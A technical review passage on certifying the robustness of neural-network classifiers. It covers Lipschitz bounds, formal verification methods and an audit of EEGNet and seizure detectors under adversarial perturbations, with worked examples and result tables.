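### Tighter estimates and their price

Rescaling the neurons can tighten the bound with little computation. In a ReLU network, dividing a neuron's incoming weights and bias by a positive number and multiplying its outgoing weights by the same number leaves every output unchanged. It changes the product of the layers' Lipschitz bounds, however, so an optimizer can search for the scaling that makes this product smallest. Kuang and colleagues tested this on a three-layer network with 100 neurons per layer, trained on the MNIST images of handwritten digits. Rescaling lowered the bound from 26.78 to 21.94 in 31 seconds.

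Semidefinite programming, a form of optimization over matrices, goes further. Its best-known use for this purpose is LipSDP, which Fazlyab and colleagues introduced in 2019. It exploits the fact that the slope of a ReLU, or of a standard ELU, lies between 0 and 1. For two inputs u and v to the same neuron, this means

(σ(u) − σ(v)) · (σ(u) − σ(v) − (u − v)) ≤ 0.

Each neuron satisfies an inequality under which its output moves in the same direction as its input, and by no more than the input does. LipSDP multiplies each neuron's inequality by a nonnegative weight and adds them up. It then searches for the weights that make the sum imply ‖F(x′) − F(x)‖² ≤ t · ‖x′ − x‖² with the smallest possible t. As *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) explains, √t is then an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant.

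The function σ(3x) − σ(2x) shows how restricting the slopes of σ tightens the bound. If the slopes could be anywhere from −1 to 1, the best bound would be 3 + 2 = 5. Restricting them to between 0 and 1 lowers it to 3. For ReLU, the true constant is 1, because the function equals x for positive inputs and 0 for negative ones. LipSDP cannot reach 1 because its inequalities allow the two neurons to have different slopes at the same x. It also ignores the biases, so its bound has to hold for the worst possible ones. According to Kuang and colleagues, ignoring the biases can loosen the bound by a factor proportional to the number of neurons in each layer.

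LipSDP's bounds are often tight, but its matrix inequality grows with the depth of the network, as *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (2026) notes. A newer method, ECLipsE, splits the problem into one step per layer. Its memory use does not grow with depth, and its bounds are nearly as tight. On the MNIST network it gave a bound of 17.88 in 4 minutes and 46 seconds, so rescaling achieved more than half of the improvement in about a tenth of the time. A full motor imagery trial has 28 times as many inputs as a 784-pixel MNIST image, so these run times are a poor guide to run times for EEG networks.

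The version of LipSDP matters as well. One variant combines the neurons' inequalities through a full matrix of weights to get a tighter bound, but researchers have reported counterexamples to the theorem behind it, so the bound may not be valid. *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (2025) avoids this problem by using a diagonal matrix, with one weight per neuron.

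Local bounds address the second loss. They limit the slope only within a neighborhood of one segment, usually by calculating the range of values each neuron can take there, with the interval and linear relaxations that formal verifiers also use. Neurons that stay in their flat part throughout the neighborhood then add nothing to the bound. The bound must hold everywhere the certificate covers. If L = 2 is valid only within 0.5 of the segment, a margin of 1.5 certifies a radius of 0.5, not the 0.53 that a global bound of 2 would give, because the slope might be steeper just outside the neighborhood. Large neighborhoods make the ranges so wide that the bound becomes uninformative, and every new segment needs a new calculation.

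Exact methods also exist, but their running time can grow exponentially with the size of the network.

### Why a sampled estimate is not a proof

CLEVER measures slopes at many sampled points near an input and uses extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, to estimate the steepest slope nearby. Du, Liu and Yan (2022) point out in *Minimum Adversarial Examples* that CLEVER needs many samples for a good estimate and cannot certify robustness.

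The largest slope in a sample cannot exceed the true maximum, and sampling can easily miss a narrow steep region when the input has thousands of dimensions. Extreme value theory extrapolates beyond the sample, but only under assumptions about how the slopes are distributed. The radius is inversely proportional to L, so underestimating L makes the radius too large. If CLEVER returned 2 for a network whose true constant near the segment is 3, a margin of 1.5 would appear to guarantee a radius of 0.53, when the true constant guarantees only 0.35. CLEVER may still be a useful indicator of robustness, but its score does not rule out a damaging perturbation.

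Errors of the same kind can occur in programs that implement theoretically sound methods. Programs often compute a spectral norm by the power method, which repeatedly multiplies a vector by the matrix. The estimate approaches the true value from below, so stopping early gives an underestimate. Brau and colleagues recommend methods that approach the norm from above, such as Gram iteration. They also describe work by Tobler and colleagues, who found exploitable errors in the reference program for GloRo, a method for training certifiable networks. In one demonstration, the program certified 98.42% of the MNIST test images at an ℓ2 budget of 1.58, although an even larger share had adversarial examples within that budget.

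The table compares the estimates. The numerical bounds are for Kuang and colleagues' MNIST network, so they are image results.

| Estimate | Tightness | Cost | Is it a proof? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product of layers | 26.78; can be extremely loose | Very low | Yes, if each layer's constant is a valid upper bound |
| Rescaled product | 21.94 | 31 seconds | Yes, on the same condition |
| ECLipsE | 17.88; nearly as tight as LipSDP | 4 minutes 46 seconds | Yes |
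| LipSDP | Often tight | Expected to take several times longer than ECLipsE | Yes, with diagonal weights |
| Local bound | Can be tight in small neighborhoods | New calculation for each segment | Yes, within the neighborhood |
| Exact method | Exact | Can grow exponentially | Yes |
| CLEVER | May be too low | Many samples for each segment | No |

### Networks with a small constant by design

One can build a network from layers whose Lipschitz constants are each at most 1, instead of analyzing a finished network. The product of these constants is then at most 1, whatever weights training produces.

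Orthogonal matrices are the usual building block because they leave the length of every vector unchanged. Multiplying the Lipschitz constants of several orthogonal layers therefore gives the exact constant of the layers combined. Brau and colleagues distinguish three ways of obtaining such layers. A penalty during training can push the weights toward orthogonality without guaranteeing it. A formula can convert unconstrained numbers into weights that are always orthogonal. Finally, the training algorithm can keep the weights orthogonal at every step.

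Meunier and colleagues' Convex Potential Layer uses a formula of the second kind, though the layer as a whole is nonlinear:

x ↦ x − (2 / ‖W‖₂²) · Wᵀσ(Wx + b).

The term after the minus sign is a gradient descent step on a convex function. Applying such a step to two points never moves them farther apart if the step is short enough, and the factor 2 / ‖W‖₂² ensures that it is.

A small Lipschitz constant yields useful certificates only if training also enlarges the margins. Otherwise, the radii are correct but close to zero. One remedy is a loss that penalizes any segment whose margin is below √2 · L · ε, which trains the network to meet the certificate's condition at the chosen perturbation budget ε.

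Networks designed for such certificates tend to be less accurate. The table gives Hu and colleagues' results on CIFAR-10, with the share of images that each network classified correctly and the share that it also certified at three ℓ2 budgets. With pixel values from 0 to 1, the smallest budget, 0.14, allows a change of 36 brightness levels out of 255 in a single color value, or about two-thirds of a level in all 3,072 values at once.

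| Network (image results) | Unaltered | Certified at 0.14 | Certified at 0.28 | Certified at 0.42 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AOL Large | 71.6% | 64.0% | 56.4% | 49.0% |
| LipNeXt, 256 million parameters | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
| LipNeXt, 512 million parameters, with generated training images | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |

Leino (2023) reports in *Limitations of Piecewise Linearity for Efficient Robustness Certification* that ordinary networks exceed 95% accuracy on the unaltered images. AOL Large is less accurate than the smaller LipNeXt but certifies more images at the largest budget. On ImageNet, a much harder set of photographs, a LipNeXt with two billion parameters classified 57.0% of images correctly and certified 41.2% at a budget of 0.14. A version trained for an ℓ2 budget of 1 classified 41.0% correctly and certified 22.4% at that budget.

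It is unclear how much of this progress would carry over to EEG, because the best CIFAR-10 figures depend on artificially generated training images. Brau and colleagues cite a measurement that doubling the CIFAR-10 training set adds about 5% to certified accuracy. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, whereas one session of BCI Competition IV 2a has 288 trials per subject. A designer might generate artificial EEG in the same way, but the certificates would help only if the network also performed well on real recordings.

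The architecture may have to change too. Hu and colleagues prove that a single-channel convolution that wraps around at the edges preserves the Euclidean norm of every signal only if it shifts the signal, possibly reversing its sign. A band-pass filter, such as those in EEGNet's first layer, cannot preserve the norm of every signal because it is meant to weaken some frequencies. Scaling the filter's peak gain to 1 still keeps the certificate valid, but any useful frequency the filter weakens contributes less to the margin.

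Attention, the core operation of transformer networks, is a greater obstacle because it has no global Lipschitz constant. Its output contains products of parts of the input, so its slope grows without limit as the input grows. Researchers have built modified versions that have a global Lipschitz constant, but Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

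### Do straight-line activations set a limit?

Leino argues that part of the looseness would remain even if L were exact. Most certified networks are piecewise linear, meaning their scores are made of flat pieces joined at creases. The points where the margin equals a given value therefore also form flat pieces. But the points at a fixed ℓ2 distance from a corner of the decision boundary form a curve, so the certificate cannot match the true distance there.

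The score max(x₁, x₂), whose sign decides the class, has a Lipschitz constant of exactly 1. At the point (0.8, 0.8), the certified radius is 0.8, but the nearest boundary point is the corner at (0, 0), at a distance of 0.8 × √2, or about 1.13. With 100 inputs, all equal to 0.8, the certified radius is still 0.8, although the true distance is 8.

Adding neurons lets the network's flat pieces approximate the missing curve. In a two-dimensional experiment, two hidden neurons were enough to draw a boundary that kept every point at the desired distance, but Leino needed about 200 to certify nearly all the points with the Lipschitz constant. Leino also proves that for any boundary a Lipschitz function can draw, some Lipschitz function achieves perfect certification, so the looseness comes from the flat pieces rather than from using a single constant. Leino proposes a smooth activation function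 that also preserves the size of gradients.

The experiment is a toy example, and Leino cautions against extrapolating from it. Trained networks partly avoid the problem by learning boundaries with blunter corners, which lowers ordinary accuracy instead of leaving robust points without a certificate. LipNeXt is not a clean counterexample. Its activation takes the absolute value of some of its inputs and is piecewise linear, but its final pooling step computes an ℓ2 norm, which is curved. It also has hundreds of millions of parameters, and Leino's argument allows for extra capacity to remedy the problem.

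Kuang and colleagues have since tested an activation close to what Leino proposed. It replaces each value x with the pair (cos x, sin x), which is smooth and preserves the length of very small changes. They constrained the product of the layers' Lipschitz bounds during training and obtained a lower classification loss than four established methods at most of the Lipschitz limits they tried. This is encouraging, but classification loss does not measure certified accuracy.

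Leino's theorem does not cover EEGNet because its ELU activation is curved for negative inputs. EEGNet is still not easy to certify, because ELU flattens out for strongly negative inputs, which shrinks changes there, and ordinary training does nothing to make the network's scores follow the distance to the boundary.

### An estimate for hyperdimensional classifiers

Lipschitz bounds also apply to classifiers that are not neural networks. Hyperdimensional computing, a lightweight alternative, encodes each input as a vector with thousands of entries. The simplest version adds up the training vectors in each class, then assigns a new input to the class whose total is most similar to the input's vector. Its low power consumption could suit wearable devices.

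*Lipschitz-based robustness estimation for hyperdimensional learning* (Yeung, Barkam and colleagues, 2025) derives three estimates of how far an input is from the boundary between two classes. Let φ(x) be the encoded input, and C₁ and C₂ the two class vectors. The score r(x) is the inner product of C₁ − C₂ with φ(x), and its sign determines the class.

The first estimate divides |r(x)| by the slope of r at x. It carries no guarantee and can greatly overstate the distance where the slope is nearly zero. The second divides |r(x)| by the steepest slope anywhere. That would be a proof if one could find the global maximum, but in practice the search may stop at a lower peak. The third divides |r(x)| by

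α · ‖C₁ − C₂‖,

where α is a Lipschitz constant of the encoder. This is more conservative, and α depends only on the encoder, but Yeung and colleagues again find it by a search that may miss the maximum.

The encoder in their experiments computes φ(x) = e^(iMx), where M is a random matrix and i is the imaginary unit. Since |e^(ia) − e^(ib)| ≤ |a − b| for real a and b, the spectral norm of M is a valid α. Using an upper bound on that norm as α makes the third estimate a certificate.

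Yeung and colleagues used artificial points in one and two dimensions and MNIST images of the digits 1 and 2, but no EEG or other body signals. On the artificial points, both Lipschitz estimates were generally below the true distance to the boundary, and the second was closer to it. On the digits, they adjusted the spread of the random matrix to increase the average estimated radius. As the radius grew, training accuracy fell, while test accuracy first rose and then fell. They then tested the classifiers with added noise rather than an adversarial attack, so the experiment does not show how close the estimates were to the true robustness.

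## What did a Lipschitz bound prove about EEGNet, and what did it leave unproven?

Bindra's preprint, dated July 9, 2026, applies the product of layer bounds to EEGNet and compares the result with what an attack can do to the same networks. *LEL* (2025) had already used Lipschitz constraints in an ensemble that recognizes emotions from EEG, and it cites preliminary studies that used them to limit how much a network's output varies between data distributions. Bindra instead compares a Lipschitz bound with each segment's margin to look for certificates. The preprint also tests how faithfully the networks' internal representations preserve the signal and whether those representations reveal who the person is.

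### How the audit worked

For each of the nine subjects in BCI Competition IV 2a, Bindra trained an EEGNet for 80 epochs on the first session and tested it on the second. The network had 2,484 trainable parameters and came from the open-source library Braindecode.

To bound the Lipschitz constant L, Bindra multiplied the bounds of the individual layers, using spectral norms for the linear and convolutional layers and conservative factors for batch normalization. The audit then ran two checks at each budget ε:

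- The output-movement check asks whether the scores moved by no more than Lε under the perturbations tried.
- The margin check asks whether a correctly classified segment has a logit margin above √2 · L · ε, which is the condition for a certificate.

A preliminary run on 16 trials, with only eight epochs of training, used random ℓ2 perturbations to measure typical sensitivity and perturbations along the gradient to search for steeper directions.

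In a separate test, Bindra used PGD to try to change the predicted class, with 40 steps, two restarts and budgets from 0.05 to 1.0. Bindra ran the same attack on the two classical pipelines, CSP+LDA and FBCSP+LDA. The table gives mean accuracy across subjects, with the drop in percentage points in brackets. The accuracies under attack are calculated by subtracting the reported drops from the accuracy on unaltered segments.

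| Budget ε | EEGNet | CSP+LDA | FBCSP+LDA | EEGNet segments certified by the margin check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (unaltered) | 59.4% | 58.6% | 61.7% | – |
| 0.05 | 53.7% (5.7) | 52.1% (6.5) | 56.4% (5.3) | 0% |
| 0.10 | 48.4% (11.0) | 45.3% (13.3) | 52.3% (9.4) | 0% |
| 0.25 | 33.7% (25.7) | 25.1% (33.5) | 37.3% (24.4) | 0% |
| 0.50 | 17.2% (42.2) | 6.8% (51.8) | 18.3% (43.4) | 0% |
| 1.00 | 3.0% (56.4) | 0.3% (58.3) | 2.7% (59.0) | 0% |

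The output-movement check passed for every subject at every budget. The "25.7%" in the preprint's abstract is the drop in accuracy, in percentage points, at a budget of 0.25. At that budget, the attack flipped 43% of the segments that EEGNet had classified correctly.

The accuracy drops are statistically significant. At 0.25, the 95% confidence interval for EEGNet's drop is 22.4 to 29.6 points, and the one-sided test gave a p-value of about 0.002, the smallest possible with nine subjects. That test is easy to pass, though, because an attack designed to cause errors will almost never raise accuracy.

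Bindra also trained networks on scrambled labels and tested them on the true ones. Their mean accuracy was 21.8%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. This makes it unlikely that an error in loading or splitting the data explains the accuracy of the networks trained on true labels, but it isn't evidence for or against the bound.

### Did a certificate fail?

According to the abstract, the certificate "remains valid" while accuracy collapses. This certificate is the output-movement check, which cannot fail if L is a valid bound. By definition, the scores never move by more than L per unit of input change, so every perturbation of size ε or less passes, whether the network resists all small perturbations or changes its answer under a tiny one. Replacing L with a number ten times as large makes the check easier to pass, even though the bound is looser.

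The check can fail only if L is calculated incorrectly, and the reference program for GloRo had this problem. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025) traces two of the program's exploitable weaknesses to bugs and a third to floating-point arithmetic. An output-movement check might catch an error like that, but if L is very loose, even a large error could go unnoticed.

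Only the margin check can certify a predicted class, and it certified none at any nonzero budget, so PGD had no certificate to break. A clinician or regulator who saw only the last column of the table would have known that the proof offered no protection. Bindra accepts much of this in the body of the preprint, describing the result as "a gap, not a contradiction" and explaining that the bound concerns output movement rather than correctness. Bindra rightly recommends reporting margin checks and attack results next to any formal bound. The audit gives no reason to distrust certificates that pass the margin check. However, *Position* (2025), a critique of the security claims made for certificates, points out that an input an attacker has already altered can have a certificate too.

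### What the classical pipelines add

The abstract also describes the gap between certification and behavior as independent of architecture because accuracy fell for all three classifiers, but only EEGNet had a candidate certificate. Bindra computed no Lipschitz bound for CSP+LDA or FBCSP+LDA and states that they are not treated as certified models, so the results for these older pipelines can't show such a gap. They show that both pipelines are about as easy to fool as EEGNet, and CSP+LDA somewhat easier.

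A global Lipschitz bound could not have certified the other two pipelines, because both use the logarithm of a signal's variance as a feature. Halving a signal's amplitude lowers this feature by log 4, or about 1.39, however weak the signal is. The weaker the signal, the smaller the perturbation needed to halve it, so the slope has no upper limit and no finite Lipschitz constant L exists.

A local bound avoids the problem. If w holds the electrode weights of one spatial filter and s is the filtered signal, a perturbation of ℓ2 size ε changes s by at most ‖w‖₂ · ε. When that is 1% of ‖s‖₂, the log-variance can change by at most −2 · log(0.99), or about 0.02. The gap between two classes' LDA scores is a weighted sum of these features plus a constant, so it can shrink by at most the sum of the features' maximum changes, each multiplied by the absolute value of its weight. If the gap is larger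 than that, the segment is certified against perturbations of size ε. The calculation takes little compute, but the resulting radii might still be small.

### Noise, lost channels and scaling

Bindra also tested the EEGNets on disturbances not optimized to cause errors. The table shows mean accuracy under these disturbances; on unaltered segments it was 59.4%. A dash means the preprint does not list the condition.

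| Disturbance | Severity 0.10 | Severity 0.25 | Severity 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 56.8% | 43.2% | 28.5% |
| Noise in the high beta band | – | 33.9% | 27.5% |
| Noise in the low gamma band | – | 43.2% | 29.3% |
| Noise in the alpha band | – | 45.6% | 31.2% |
| Lost channels | 43.8% | 35.0% | 30.7% |

The preprint does not define the severity scale. For noise, it is presumably the noise's standard deviation relative to the signal's, and for lost channels, the share of electrodes lost. On that reading, losing about two of the 22 electrodes causes a drop of more than 15 percentage points.

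The drop in accuracy understates how unstable the predictions are. Gaussian noise at 0.10 lowered accuracy by only 2.7 points but changed 16.2% of the predictions. Some of those changes replaced one wrong answer with another or corrected a mistake. Shifting the segment in time by 32, presumably samples, lowered accuracy by 1.7 points and changed 12.5% of the predictions.

Multiplying the segments' amplitude by 0.5 reduced accuracy to 29.8%, and multiplying it by 1.5 reduced accuracy to 47.2%. We can infer little from these results about the effect of a faulty amplifier, because Bindra rescaled the segments after standardization. If an amplifier's gain halved on all channels, the signal would shrink before standardization. Standardization would then divide it by a standard deviation that had also halved, which would remove the change completely.

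At severity 0.50, six of the disturbances reduced accuracy at least as much as PGD did at 0.25, but the two numbers measure different things. If the segments have 11,264 inputs, as the network's parameter count suggests, Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.10 has an ℓ2 norm of about 0.10 × √11,264, or 10.6. If the audit's budgets are in ℓ2, that is more than ten times the largest one, so no certificate at those budgets would cover it. The noise results are more relevant to randomized smoothing, which depends on a classifier's accuracy under Gaussian noise.

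### Which norm did the attack use?

The gap between proof and attack depends on the norm of the PGD budgets. Bindra does not state the norm, and the preprint links to no code that would show which one was used. The natural reading is that the attack uses ℓ2, because the margin condition, with its factor √2, and the random perturbations are in ℓ2. Two comparisons also support this reading.

Other groups' attacks lowered EEGNet's accuracy far more with ℓ∞ budgets of this size. On the same subjects and sessions, Rehman and Shafique's PGD attack left 22.8% accuracy at a budget of 0.005. If Bindra's budgets were in ℓ∞, the audit's networks would have kept 53.7% accuracy at a budget ten times as large. The results of Zhang and Wu and of Chen and colleagues are also hard to reconcile with Bindra's budgets being in ℓ∞.

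The figures are consistent when read as ℓ2 budgets. Rehman and Shafique's perturbations all fit within an ℓ2 budget of 0.79, so accuracy at that budget should be no higher than 22.8%. In the audit, accuracy was 17.2% at a budget of 0.50 and 3.0% at 1.00.

The noise results support the same conclusion. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.25 and an ℓ∞ perturbation that moves every sample by 0.25 have almost the same ℓ2 size, but the second is aimed at the classifier's weak points. In Zhang and Wu's experiment, aiming the perturbation made a difference of about 50 percentage points. In the audit, the difference was less than ten points, with accuracy at 43.2% under noise at 0.25 and 33.7% under PGD at 0.25. A poorly tuned ℓ∞ attack could also produce these numbers, so someone would need to check the code to settle the question.

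Under the ℓ2 reading, the proof and the attack cover the same set of perturbations, so the table shows how loose the bound could be. At a perturbation size of 0.05, the bound certifies no test segments, while the true share that is both correctly classified and robust is between 0% and 53.7%. At 1.00, that share is at most 3.0%, so the certified accuracy of zero is too low by at most 3.0 percentage points.

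Under the ℓ∞ reading, a budget of 0.05 would allow perturbations with an ℓ2 norm of up to 5.3, and a budget of 1.00 would allow up to 106, as large as the segment itself. The attack results would then set no useful upper limit on true robust accuracy at an ℓ2 budget of 0.05, and it could be as high as 59.4%. The certified share would still be zero, because an ℓ∞ certificate derived from the same L needs a margin about 106 (√11,264) times as large as the ℓ2 certificate does. PGD's perturbations could also be far larger in ℓ2 than ε, so nothing would guarantee that the scores moved by less than Lε. If such perturbations still passed the output-movement check, L would have to be extremely loose.

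### A true bound that certifies nothing

A better proof can repair only one of the two weaknesses the audit found, because the other is that the networks themselves are fragile. If the attack budgets are read as ℓ2 norms, PGD changed the classification of half of the correctly classified segments at a budget between 0.25 and 0.50, or about 0.3 by interpolation. Even a perfect certification method could therefore give the median one of these segments a radius of at most about 0.3, compared with the segment's norm of 106. A stronger attack might lower that limit.

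The bound is also too loose to certify whatever robustness exists, but the audit does not show how loose it is. Zero coverage at 0.05 means that every correctly classified segment has a certified radius of 0.05 or less. The radii could be 0.04, so that a modestly tighter bound would yield certificates at 0.05, or they could be a millionth of that. The condition M ≤ √2 · L · 0.05 implies only that L is at least 14 times the largest margin, and Bindra reports neither L nor the margins. Publishing the certified radii would show how far the bound falls short, without any new experiment.

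Bindra concedes that a global product of layer bounds is conservative and that this looseness explains part of the gap, but says it is "untested" whether tighter bounds would close the gap for EEG. The evidence is also narrow. The preprint uses two scalp EEG data sets, but the certification experiment uses only the motor imagery one, which has nine subjects. The preprint doesn't cover implanted electrodes, high-density arrays or decoders that adapt during use.

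EEGNet's bound could be tightened with little extra work because the network has only two ELU activations. At test time, the layers before the first ELU (a temporal convolution, a spatial convolution and two batch normalizations) are all linear, as are the layers between the two ELUs and those after the second. An analyst could merge each group into a single linear map and still get a valid global bound, using three spectral norms instead of about ten. This would avoid most of the looseness that comes from multiplying the norms of layers that amplify different directions most.

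Tighter bounds are hard to compute even though EEGNet has few weights. It reuses the same filters at every time step, which keeps the weight count low, but each use is a separate neuron. With 512 time steps, the two ELU layers have about 10,000 neurons in total, which is a lot for semidefinite methods like LipSDP to handle.

Image research gives some reason to expect more from Lipschitz certificates than the audit obtained. *Unlocking Deterministic Robustness Certification on ImageNet* found that fast Lipschitz bounds are loose for conventional residual networks, in which shortcuts carry a layer's input past it. It redesigned the shortcut blocks to make the bound tighter, and trained with a loss that widens the margin against several competing classes at once. The resulting networks could be certified even on ImageNet. Bindra's EEGNets were trained in the ordinary way, with nothing to keep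 L small relative to the margins.

As the next step, Bindra proposes computing tighter local estimates of L around real recordings. These estimates would certify robustness only if they were valid upper bounds, which CLEVER's sampled estimates are not.

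## What has formal verification proved about seizure detectors?

A Lipschitz constant for a whole network has to hold for every possible input, but formal verification considers only one segment and the perturbations allowed around it. It computes what the network can output for those inputs. Anahita Baninajjar and colleagues at Lund University have applied it to seizure detectors in several papers since 2023. Their certificates cover small networks, each trained for one patient, for perturbations of at most 0.01 in ℓ∞ norm.

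### Pushing a box through the network

Within an ℓ∞ budget of ε, each sample xᵢ of a segment can independently take any value from xᵢ − ε to xᵢ + ε. Interval analysis, the simplest method, uses these ranges to compute a range for every neuron in the first layer, then uses those to compute ranges for the second layer, and so on up to the class scores. If the predicted class's range of scores lies entirely above every other class's range, no perturbation within the budget can change the prediction.

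For a linear layer Wx + b, it helps to write each range as a center c and a radius r. The layer turns them into

c′ = Wc + b and r′ = |W| · r,

where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. A ReLU replaces any negative end of a range with zero. The whole calculation costs about twice as much as classifying the segment.

The ranges after the first linear layer are exact, but later ones are usually too wide because interval analysis ignores that neurons share inputs. Suppose two identical filters receive the same input, and each output lies between −0.1 and 0.1. If the next neuron subtracts one output from the other, the result is always zero. But interval analysis uses only the range of each output, so it allows for one being 0.1 while the other is −0.1 and gives the difference a range of −0.2 to 0.2.

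The same problem arises throughout an EEG network, because a filter that slides along the signal uses each sample many times. For example, suppose a filter subtracts each sample from the next one, and its outputs are then averaged over 32 time steps. Each output can change by up to 2ε, but the average can change by only 2ε/32, because all samples except the first and last cancel. Interval analysis still allows the average to change by 2ε, so its bound is 32 times too large. Merging the filter and the average into one linear map removes the error, but this is impossible when a nonlinear function separates them.

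### Lines instead of ranges

If a verifier stores the output of each filter as a linear expression in x, the subtraction gives x − x = 0 and nothing is lost. ReLU complicates this because it is not linear when its input can be either positive or negative. For an input x between l < 0 and u > 0, three inequalities enclose the output z:

z ≥ 0, z ≥ x and z ≤ u(x − l) / (u − l).

They form a triangle around the bent graph of the ReLU, and no smaller convex region contains that graph. If l and u have the same sign, the ReLU is linear on the whole range and needs no approximation.

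If a ReLU follows each of the two identical filters, both outputs lie between 0 and 0.1 and are always equal, so their difference is still zero. Interval analysis allows a difference of up to 0.1 in either direction.

DeepPoly, which Singh and colleagues introduced in 2019, bounds each neuron's output with one line below it and one above it. It then substitutes these lines backward, layer by layer, until the bound depends only on the input. In the example, the upper line is 0.5x + 0.05, and DeepPoly uses either 0 or x as the lower line. With 0 as the lower line, the difference is at most 0.5x + 0.05, which reaches 0.1 at x = 0.1, no better than interval analysis. But any lower line through the origin with a slope between 0 and 1 is valid. With a slope of 0.5, the x terms cancel and the bound drops to 0.05. Newer verifiers search for the slopes that give the best bound.

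A linear program keeps all three inequalities for every uncertain ReLU. The solver minimizes the predicted class's score minus another class's score, subject to all the inequalities at once. If the minimum is positive for every other class, the segment has a certificate. The linear program usually gives tighter bounds than fixed lines but takes more time. In the example, it also gives 0.05.

| Method | What it keeps for each uncertain ReLU | Largest difference allowed in the example |
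|---|---|---|
| Interval analysis | Lowest and highest value | 0.1 |
| DeepPoly | One line below, one above | 0.1 |
| Lines with optimized slopes | One adjustable line below, one above | 0.05 |
| Linear program | All three inequalities | 0.05 |
| Exact search | The ReLU itself | 0 |

The Lund group's seizure detectors also contain max-pooling layers, which keep only the largest value in each group of neighbors. Baninajjar, Rezine and Aminifar (2025), in *Formal Local Implication Between Two Neural Networks*, enclose such a layer with linear inequalities too. The output is at least as large as every value in the group, and at most

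Σ(xⱼ − lⱼ) + max lⱼ,

where lⱼ is the lowest value that xⱼ can take. With two values that can each range from 0 to 1, this upper limit is x₁ + x₂. When both are 0.5, it allows an output of 1, twice the true maximum. EEGNet averages groups of values instead, which is a linear operation and adds no such error.

### Exact search and unfinished proofs

A ReLU is linear as long as its input keeps the same sign, so an exact verifier can split the problem into cases. In the example, the difference is x − x when x is positive and 0 − 0 when x is negative, so it is zero either way. But each ReLU whose input could have either sign can double the number of cases, so 30 of them can produce more than a billion. Marabou and its predecessor Reluplex combine case splitting with linear reasoning that rules out many cases at once.

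A verifier can end in four ways:

- Robust: it has proved that no perturbation within the budget changes the class.
- Not robust: it has found a perturbation that does.
- Inconclusive: its over-approximation includes a wrong answer, but the network may be unable to produce it.
- Timed out: it stopped before it could decide.

A segment may still be robust when the linear program fails to certify it. The program's solution includes a candidate input, which an analyst can run through the real network. If the class changes, the segment is not robust. Otherwise the result remains inconclusive, because the solution may rely on activation values that the triangle relaxation allows but the ReLU cannot produce.

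Suppose a detector classifies 85 of 100 segments correctly. A verifier certifies 30 of these as robust, finds perturbations that cause misclassification for 20, reaches no conclusion on 25 and runs out of time on 10. The true robust accuracy is then between 30% and 65%. Counting the 35 undecided segments as vulnerable gives 30%, which could understate robust accuracy by up to 35 percentage points. Leaving them out of the total raises the figure to 46% (30 of 65).

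### Certificates for personal seizure detectors

*SafeDeep* (Baninajjar, Hosseini and colleagues, 2023) verified many seizure detection networks with linear programs. The tool starts with a coarse convex approximation of the network, refines it where necessary, and can run the refinements in parallel. It was consistently more precise than ERAN, a tool based on over-approximation, and scaled better than Reluplex. Baninajjar's doctoral thesis, *Towards Trustworthy Machine Learning in High-Stakes Decision Making* (2026), describes a related strategy that tightens the approximation one layer at a time, without checking every combination of active and inactive neurons.

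Besides improving the verifier, one can get more certificates by changing the network. Baninajjar, Rezine and Aminifar do this in *VNN* (2023). After ordinary training, they adjust the weights so that as many as possible become zero while the network behaves almost as before. They call the result a verification-friendly neural network.

The tests used CHB-MIT and 23 personal networks. Each network had 2,048 inputs from two electrode pairs, F7–T7 and F8–T8, one on each side of the head. At 256 samples a second, that is four seconds of two channels. The first convolutional layer had three filters, each 100 steps long, and the second had five, each 200 steps long. Max-pooling followed each convolutional layer, and the last pooling layer fed a dense layer with 40 neurons.

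Removing weights lowered mean accuracy from 85.7% to 82.5% and reduced the standard deviation across patients from 14.8 to 9.6 percentage points, so the loss was not the same for everyone. A detector with this mean accuracy can still work poorly for a particular patient, and it is impossible to determine from accuracy alone how many of the errors were missed seizures.

The ℓ∞ budgets ranged from 0.0001 to 0.01. ERAN certified up to 9 times as many segments for the sparse networks as for the original ones, and SafeDeep certified up to 24 times as many. These ratios alone don't determine what share of segments was certified, since a 24-fold increase could be from 0.5% to 12% or from 4% to 96%. But the share can't exceed 100%, so SafeDeep certified at most about 4% of the original networks' segments wherever the 24-fold increase occurred, and ERAN certified at most about 11% wherever the 9-fold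 increase occurred.

Sparsity may have increased the number of certificates in two ways. First, a filter with fewer weights can be less sensitive to perturbations. If a filter has 100 weights whose absolute values average 0.1, an ℓ∞ budget of 0.01 can move its output by up to 0.1. If only 20 of those weights remain and their average size is unchanged, the output can move by only 0.02. Second, this narrower range is less likely to include zero, so the verifier needs fewer triangles and loses less precision. Running a strong attack on the original and sparse networks at the same budgets would help to separate real gains in robustness from gains in the verifier's precision.

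It is also unclear how large these budgets are relative to the EEG, because *VNN* does not state how the inputs were scaled. If they were scaled to a standard deviation of 1, the largest budget would be 1% of a standard deviation. If they were scaled to the range 0 to 1, it would be 1% of the full range, which could be many times as large in microvolts. A perturbation within the largest budget has an ℓ2 norm of at most 0.01 × √2,048, or about 0.45, in the same unknown units.

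Exact verification would show how much of the remaining gap is due to over-approximation. *VNN* also reports Marabou tests that separate robust, non-robust and timed-out cases, but only for networks that classify MNIST images. These networks have 784 inputs, compared with 2,048 for the seizure detectors.

### Does a compressed detector keep the original's decisions?

A wearable seizure detector has little memory and power, so developers often compress the network before installing it. They may remove small weights (pruning), store the weights with fewer bits (quantization), or train a smaller network to imitate the original (distillation). A certificate for the original network does not apply to the compressed one, because the two compute different functions.

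Baninajjar and colleagues compare two networks over the same neighborhood of an EEG segment. One network locally implies another if the second correctly classifies every perturbed segment within the budget that the first does. For a device maker, it is useful to show that the original detector implies the compressed one, meaning that the compressed detector recognizes the seizure wherever the original does.

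To prove this, they compare the networks' margins. Let m_o(x) be the original network's score for the correct class minus its score for another class, and let m_c(x) be the same margin for the compressed network. They compute a lower bound on

min (m_c(x + δ) − m_o(x + δ)) over all δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε.

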